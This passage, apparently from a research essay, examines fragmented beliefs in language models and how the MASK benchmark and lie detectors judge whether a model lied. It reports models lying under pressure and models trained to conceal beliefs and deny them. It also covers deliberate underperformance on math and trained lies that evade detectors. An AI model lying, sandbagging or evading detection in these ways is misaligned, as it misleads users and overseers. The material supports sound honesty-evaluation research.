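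A model's reports can also be inconsistent with its reasoning. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave the small model Qwen2.5 3B an object's color and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. They found one small part of the activations that controlled which color the model reported and another that controlled who it said should get the object. Altering the first part changed every reported color but no recipients, while altering the second changed every recipient and 32% of the reported colors. The two parts were less separate in Falcon3 3B, where altering the part for color reports also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

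### One slot for what is true and what Anna thinks

Models also have to handle conflicting information without mixing it up. If a capable model is told that Anna believes a red cup is blue, it answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked the cup's actual color. It might store Anna's beliefs and the facts in separate places, or it might store all the colors in the same form and select the right one when needed.

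Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found evidence for the second arrangement in models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights. They searched for a small part of the activations that controls the model's answer. Copying this part from a prompt about a red cup into one about a blue cup makes the model say "red". The part that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, and vice versa, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect in the three main models. They call this part a value slot.

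Whether the model answered with the cup's real color or the color Anna believed it to be depended on another part of its activations, at the end of the question, which the researchers call a router. When they copied in a router from a prompt about a different object in a different color, the model switched between the cup's two colors in every case, matching the copied router. It never gave the other object's color, so the router selected which answer to give but did not supply the color itself. Removing the router for beliefs from OLMo-2 7B reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

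A probe could perfectly distinguish, from the activations at a color word, whether the color belonged to Anna's belief or to reality, but that information isn't in the part of the activations that controls the answer.

In their other paper, Steele and colleagues found that models use similar internal mechanisms for paintings, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. A router trained on one of these types of context could largely control the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part of the activations and 1 is the router's effect on its own type of context, its effect on the other types averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in three small models.

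All of this concerns the text's description of Anna, whose belief isn't the model's own. Steele and colleagues also take no position on whether the internal states count as beliefs. The same arrangement could still help explain role-play. If a router also selects between what the assistant takes to be true and what a character would say, Gemma could argue both sides about consciousness without a separate set of beliefs for each. Researchers could test this by looking for a router in conversations like those Lampinen and colleagues used.

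### What an edit to the banana would tell us

Conflicting answers could come from separate stores of information, from one store that the model searches badly for some questions, or from one belief that the model converts into answers in different ways. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could find the internal state that makes Claude name yellow as the color of bananas and change it so that Claude names red instead. They could then ask Claude whether bananas are yellow and see whether that answer has changed too.

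| Arrangement | Answer after the edit | What would resolve an ordinary conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Yes, because the check uses another store | Correcting the store that contains the error |
| One store with uneven access | No, if the question brings out the edited information | A reminder, or activating the information directly |
| One belief with different output maps | No, unless the final steps distort the answer | Adjusting the final steps for one format |

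Bendaña and Mandelbaum use "fragmentation" to mean that beliefs are held in separate stores, while uneven access to information is enough under Elga and Rayo's tables. A model that uses different output maps to produce different answers from the same belief isn't fragmented.

Each arrangement fits some of the evidence. The transfers between rating and classification in Qwen2.5 7B suggest different output maps. Claude's count of the characters in a line looks more like uneven access, because the count became available for reasoning only when a question required it. The Spanish passage most resembles separate stores, because changing the language Claude reported didn't affect the language it wrote in. But both kinds of information had just come from the same passage, so this is quite different from a conflict between two long-held beliefs.

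Most of these experiments also changed activations, not weights. The weights could store a fact twice and still produce the same activations in two tasks, or store it once and use it through two separate routes. Shared activations therefore don't show that the weights hold only one version of a fact. Researchers can test that more directly by changing the weights, for example by training a model on a new fact and checking which of its other answers change.

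## Finding out what a model believes and judging whether it lied

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so we can't tell whether a model lied without knowing what it believed. AI companies including xAI and Anthropic measure lying with a test called MASK, which elicits a model's belief in one conversation and compares it with what the model says in another. If the model's beliefs are fragmented, the two conversations may bring out different beliefs, and the comparison can give the wrong result.

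### How MASK counts lies

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wanted to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but honest, while one that knows the facts and denies them is dishonest. They assembled 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with one value to fill in, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For most examples, the test has five steps:

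1. The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times, in neutral terms and with no reason to lie.
2. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they ask two more questions that approach it indirectly. If the answers conflict, or the model says it doesn't know, they record that it has no belief.
3. In a separate conversation, they give the model a prompt that makes a false statement useful, for instance because a press statement would look better with it.
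4. Another language model reads each reply and records which value it commits to. A reply such as "some people say" commits to none.
5. A program compares the value the model stated under pressure with the value it believed. If they differ, the model lied.

The researchers tried to avoid changing what the model believes. They left out prompts claiming that "new evidence suggests" something, as well as obvious fiction. But in one of the six types of example, the instructions privately give the model a fact, and the researchers count that fact as its belief.

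The honesty score is 100% minus the share of all examples in which the model lied. Evasive replies and missing beliefs are included in the total but don't count as lies, so a model can score well by rarely committing to anything. The table shows this for four models from the original study.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |
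| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% |

The tiny Llama model has the best score of the four, but it lied in 49% of the cases the test could classify as honest or dishonest, compared with 36% for Claude. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation were more accurate but had lower honesty scores. The relationship between computation and honesty weakened when they left out examples on which a model had no belief.

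GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples on a single try and in 63.0% at least once in ten tries. If every try in every example had carried the same 44.5% chance of a lie, GPT-4o would have lied at least once in nearly all of them. So whether it lied depended more on the example than on random sampling.

The labels would contain some errors even if beliefs were unified. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. The consistency check also lets through some guesses, because a model that answers a yes-or-no question at random five times will give the same answer all five times about 6% of the time.

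### What the newer scores measure

These models are now old. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a rate of 0.67%, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90%. But these two figures come from MASK-Rectified, a version that doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. The fall from 27% to 0.67% could come from a more honest model, the new rule or other changes to the test.

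Companies can use these numbers when deciding whether to release a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, quotes a 2025 policy under which xAI would deploy a model if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below 50%. The post adds that xAI soon released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. By Grok 4.5, xAI was treating the rate as a "release indicator" rather than a pass-or-fail test.

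Newer models can be less honest than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The model more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows are false when it judges that the claims would do little harm.

### The belief that matters is the one behind the statement

Let $S$ be what the model says under pressure, $B_0$ the belief that researchers elicit in a neutral context, and $B_c$ the belief that is active in the context where the model says $S$. MASK and a correct verdict use different comparisons:

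$$\text{MASK records a lie when } S \ne B_0, \qquad \text{a lie requires } S \ne B_c$$

A lie also requires an intention to make someone believe $S$. Ren and colleagues built that into their scenarios and didn't check it separately.

If $B_0$ and $B_c$ are the same, the two comparisons agree. If they differ, the verdict can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a model says in a neutral conversation that a shrub is poisonous to rabbits. A garden nursery then uses the model as a sales assistant, and this role brings out a fragment in which the shrub is harmless. When the assistant tells a customer that the shrub is safe, MASK records a lie even though the statement is sincere.

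MASK can also make the opposite error. Suppose the model says in a neutral conversation that the shrub is safe, but retrieves the information that it is poisonous when playing a toxicologist employed by the nursery. To please the nursery, the toxicologist tells the customer that the shrub is safe. MASK records this lie as honest because it matches the belief the model expressed in the neutral conversation.

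For yes-or-no propositions, MASK gives the wrong verdict whenever the two beliefs differ and the model answers clearly, because $S$ must then match exactly one of the beliefs. In an invented example of 100 conversations, the beliefs differ in 20.

| | Conversations | Real lies | Lies that MASK records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are the same | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Beliefs differ | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 25 |

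In the second row, the model makes 15 sincere statements that MASK records as lies and tells 5 lies that MASK records as honest. MASK therefore reports a rate of 25% when the true rate is 15%, and only 10 of the 25 statements it flags are lies. In general, if the beliefs differ in a share $d$ of conversations, and the model lies in a share $\ell$ of those, then

$$\text{MASK's rate} - \text{true rate} = d\,(1-2\ell)$$

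Here that is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.5)$, or 10 percentage points. If the model had instead lied in 15 of the 20 conversations, MASK would have reported 15% when the true rate was 25%. If the model had lied in 10 of them, the reported rate would have been correct, though half of the 20 statements MASK flagged would have been sincere.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give evidence that the two beliefs can differ. They told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then kept claiming to be Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make it stop without strong contrary evidence or unusual prompts. They didn't see the same effect when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, so obedience to instructions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They conclude that the first prompt changed what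 Gemini believed about itself.

In this case, the instruction may have given the model new evidence rather than activated a different fragment, because a model has little evidence about its own name beyond its training and its instructions. But the problem for MASK is the same either way.

Smith and colleagues also found signs that models treat many MASK prompts as fiction. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture before declaring the facility secure. When they asked it who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. After MASK conversations, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If the model thinks it is writing a scene, it isn't asserting anything, and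 we can't use either comparison to determine whether it lied.

xAI's revised scoring deals with this problem, but a grader then has to decide when role-play is obvious. A model that denies a security breach in a theatrical style might escape a charge that the same denial in plain prose would earn.

### Getting closer to the active belief

Researchers could start by eliciting the belief in more ways, and keep only the claims on which the model's answer stays the same across languages, roles and tasks. If the model treats the shrub as poisonous in all of these conditions, it probably still believes this when it works for the nursery. But this method discards the claims on which the model's beliefs are fragmented, so the score covers only its firmest beliefs. It also requires many more questions and still doesn't test the pressured context. A model that lies in every condition would pass, because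 its answer to the neutral question is also a lie and $S$ matches it. A model with a goal to hide from its developers would have a reason to lie like this.

Researchers can also ask again inside the pressured conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model's memory is easy to reset. Researchers can therefore copy the conversation, end each copy with a different question, and compare the answers without one affecting another.

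Ren and colleagues similarly questioned GPT-4o after it had replied to a MASK prompt. They sent a message meant to remove the pressure, then asked whether its statement was true. The model's reports of having lied or told the truth agreed with MASK's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that many of the statements MASK flagged weren't sincere. But removing the pressure can also take the model out of its role, which may bring back the fragment it used in the neutral conversation. The model would then sincerely disown its earlier statement, even though it believed that statement when it made it.

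Keeping the pressure on avoids this problem but gives a model that lied the same reason to lie again. Smith and colleagues observe that questioning is unreliable when a model is sustaining a lie, so researchers have to infer its current belief from its statements in other contexts. That inference assumes the belief stays the same across contexts, which is what the researchers wanted to check.

A better follow-up would keep the assistant's role and change only the incentive. The nursery could tell its assistant that it no longer earns commission on the shrub. If the assistant then says the shrub is poisonous, the incentive was affecting either what it believed or what it was willing to say. A model that lies consistently would still say the shrub is safe.

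Researchers can also check whether the belief guides other choices. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to hold a secret belief about the user and to deny having it. One model believed that the user was a woman. When the user asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", it used the feminine "je suis allée", but it said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly.

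The translation came from a different conversation, so on its own it shows only that the belief was active in that conversation. The model's reasoning before the denial is better evidence, because the model wrote there that it knew the user was female and should deny this. To get evidence from the model's choices alone, researchers would need to put the translation and the question in the same conversation.

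Such tests are hard to design, because the belief has to affect the choice without the model realizing that the choice reveals it. With people, researchers can pay for accurate answers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a rule that pays someone who announces a probability of $x$

$$1-(1-x)^2 \text{ dollars if the claim is true,} \qquad 1-x^2 \text{ dollars if it is false}$$

Someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.7 expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 0.7 and 75 cents by announcing 0.9, so an honest report earns the most. But a language model can't receive the money, and the prospect of it may not affect the model's answers. Researchers have to rely on whatever goal already guides those answers, such as translating correctly, and they may misidentify that goal.

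A thorough liar could make its other choices fit the lie, but doing so everywhere would require sacrifices. An assistant that concealed the shrub's toxicity would also have to leave the warning off the warehouse labels and recommend the shrub to colleagues with rabbits. If it did all this, an interpretationist would have little reason left to say it believed the shrub was poisonous.

The last option is to look inside the model. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. But the "correct answer" features were more active on the right option than on the wrong one for about 93% of the questions, so the model apparently still had the right information when it gave wrong answers.

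The researchers traced the errors to a feature associated with refusing a request and offering something else. This feature interfered with the attention heads that normally pick out the right option, and suppressing it restored accuracy to 93%. Guessing would score 50% on two-option questions, while a model that knew the answers and meant to mislead the user could have picked the wrong option nearly every time. The model's near-chance accuracy therefore looks more like the effect of a refusal than a plan to deceive. A wrong answer isn't necessarily a lie just because the right information is present in the activations.

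Internal evidence requires access to activations, which companies rarely give outsiders. Researchers also have to know that a signal tracks belief before they can use it to detect lies, and a model could learn to lie without producing the signal.

### Testing lie detectors

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they already know are lies, which are hard to get. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a model is asked dangerous biology questions and told that a correct answer will help the user build a weapon. A wrong answer on this test can look like deception even when the model hides nothing. Gemma 3 27B, for example, often picked a wrong letter and then announced that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. It seems to have been trying to refuse while following an instruction to reply with one letter.

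Training a model to lie doesn't show what it believes either. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may just produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A lie detector that fails on such a model may therefore be a bad detector, or the model may not have been lying.

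*Telling FIBS* (2026) makes the task easier by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. In some of its cases, the transcript alone establishes the belief. In others, the evidence is that the model learned to predict a set of training texts well, which it could do only by learning the fact. This second kind of evidence shows that the information is somewhere in the weights, but if the model's beliefs are fragmented, that information may be inactive when the model makes the false statement.

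Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in the context where it lies, which in the notation above means that the statement must conflict with $B_c$. They note that some earlier work required only that the model hold the contrary belief in some context.

They trained 13 models with seven kinds of secret, such as deliberately doing badly on math questions in English. They removed training examples in which the model's reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. Then they tested whether the secret affected unfamiliar tasks. Among the models with a secret about the user's gender, one version of Qwen acted on it in 60% of cases and a newer version in 78%. The models trained to do badly at math reasoned about doing so on 94% of new math questions. Even a model with a perfectly unified belief wouldn't reach 100%, since the tasks made the belief relevant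 but didn't always require it.

Cooney and colleagues also built a larger test in which prompts encouraged 31 models either to tell the truth or to lie about trivia. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so this test relies on $B_0$, as MASK does. They acknowledge that role-play prompts might change what a model believes, and they use the test mainly to compare detectors.

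The table shows how well three detectors did on both kinds of lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. The last column shows how often the detector scores a lie higher than an honest reply. Guessing would score 0.50 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Correct ranking, trained lies |
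|---|---|---|---|
| A probe that reads activations during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| A probe that reads activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| A classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

All three detectors did much worse on trained lies. The first two still ranked lies above honest replies 75% of the time, so part of the failure came from a badly placed cut-off. The researchers had set it so that the detector would flag only 1% of replies in ordinary text. The second probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, when the researchers prompted a model to keep the gender secret instead of training it to. This suggests that training made the lies harder to detect, even though the behavior was the same.

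A fourth detector, a language model that read each model's reasoning as well as its reply, scored 0.82 on trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret, so the test favored a detector that reads reasoning. They call the problem circular because researchers must already have some way to detect a lie before they can show that a model holds a hidden belief. Their test therefore can't include lies that leave no trace, which might be the kind a capable liar would tell. Smith and colleagues expect that future models may be able to plan a deception without writing it down.

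Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other methods. They didn't train any models to evade the detectors. Such training would presumably lower the scores further.

### Is a convenient change of belief dishonest?

Suppose the nursery's assistant believes the shrub is poisonous when a worried owner asks, but believes it is safe whenever a sale depends on the answer. It tells customers what it believes at the time. If honesty means that a model says what it believes, each of these statements is honest.

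There is a good case for not calling the assistant's statement a lie. A liar knows that the statement is false, but the assistant isn't using any information that would show this when it speaks. People also forget things at convenient moments, and we distinguish a seller who forgot about a fault from one who hid it. If every statement that conflicted with any of the speaker's beliefs counted as a lie, Egan's friend who tried to turn on a computer during a power cut would have been lying by saying, on the way upstairs, "I'll check my email." The remedy also differs, because a liar needs a reason to say what it believes, while this assistant needs to use what it knows about poisons in its sales conversations.

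On the other hand, the assistant's errors aren't like ordinary forgetting if they always favor the sale. We blame a doctor who sincerely forgets a drug's side effects whenever the manufacturer is paying, because the doctor could have remembered and had a duty to. The customer's rabbit is also in as much danger as if the assistant had lied. And if developers penalize only statements that conflict with the active belief, training can reduce the penalty either by changing what the model says or by changing what it believes under pressure. The second change would produce a model that passes every honesty test and still misleads people when convenient.

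Whether the assistant lied also depends on who the believer is. If the believer is the instance in the sales conversation, it has only one belief about the shrub and states it. If the believer is a persona that spans many conversations, it has the contrary information and fails to use it when using it would be disadvantageous.

It seems best to reserve "lie" for statements that conflict with the model's active belief, and to treat switching beliefs when convenient as a separate fault. Reversing the incentive can distinguish this fault from harmless fragmentation. The nursery could reward its assistant for steering customers away from the shrub while keeping the role and the facts the same. If the assistant now believes that the shrub is poisonous, its belief is following the reward. If it still believes that the shrub is safe, the sales role is more likely to be bringing out bad information,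 which isn't dishonest.

MASK's comparison is useful even where it is wrong about whether the model lied. A conflict between $S$ and $B_0$ shows that we can't rely on the model to say the same thing under pressure as it does without pressure. Developers could report how often these conflicts occur, and say the model lied only where they have evidence about $B_c$.

### Reporting an access table

A researcher who wants to know what a model believes about a claim could follow these steps:

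1. Choose the elicitation conditions before seeing any answers. They should include the setting in which people will use the model and at least one in which a false answer would be useful.
2. In each condition, ask for a probability in several framings, and repeat each question in new conversations.
3. In the same conversations, include a choice that depends on the claim but doesn't mention it.
4. Where there is pressure, copy the conversation and remove or reverse the incentive without changing the role.
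5. Report the results for each condition, including how much the answers vary within it and how much the conditions differ from one another.

Here are invented results for the claim that the shrub is poisonous to rabbits, with 20 conversations in each condition. The dependent choice is whether the model adds a poison warning to a label it writes for the warehouse. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically fall from their average.

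| Elicitation condition | Average stated probability | Spread | Labels with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question in English | 0.92 | 0.04 | 19 of 20 |
| Neutral question in Japanese | 0.86 | 0.07 | 18 of 20 |
| Planning a garden | 0.90 | 0.05 | 19 of 20 |
| Selling, no commission | 0.88 | 0.05 | 18 of 20 |
| Selling, with commission | 0.14 | 0.06 | 18 of 20 |

The overall average is 0.74, which doesn't describe the model in any condition. The typical spread within a condition is about 0.05, and the spread between the averages is 0.30, so differences between conditions account for about 97% of the variance.

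With commission at stake, the model answers that the shrub is almost certainly safe but still labels it as poisonous. It is using the information in that context, so its answer to the customer is probably a lie. If it had put a warning on only 2 of the 20 labels, a second fragment would be the better explanation. The researcher would then reverse the incentive to see whether the fragment was a convenient one. Neither result would rule out a liar careful enough to falsify the labels too, so the report should include "undetermined" as a possible verdict and state which checks the researcher ran.

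This is a lot of work for one claim, and a single stated probability is often enough. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well when the prompt contains the facts of the case, the model can reason before it answers, and nothing rewards a false answer. If these conditions hold and a few trial questions in other settings give nearly the same figure, a researcher can reasonably report one number. One number isn't enough when the model has to recall an obscure fact in another language, when its role rewards a false answer, or when the question is about the model's own goals.
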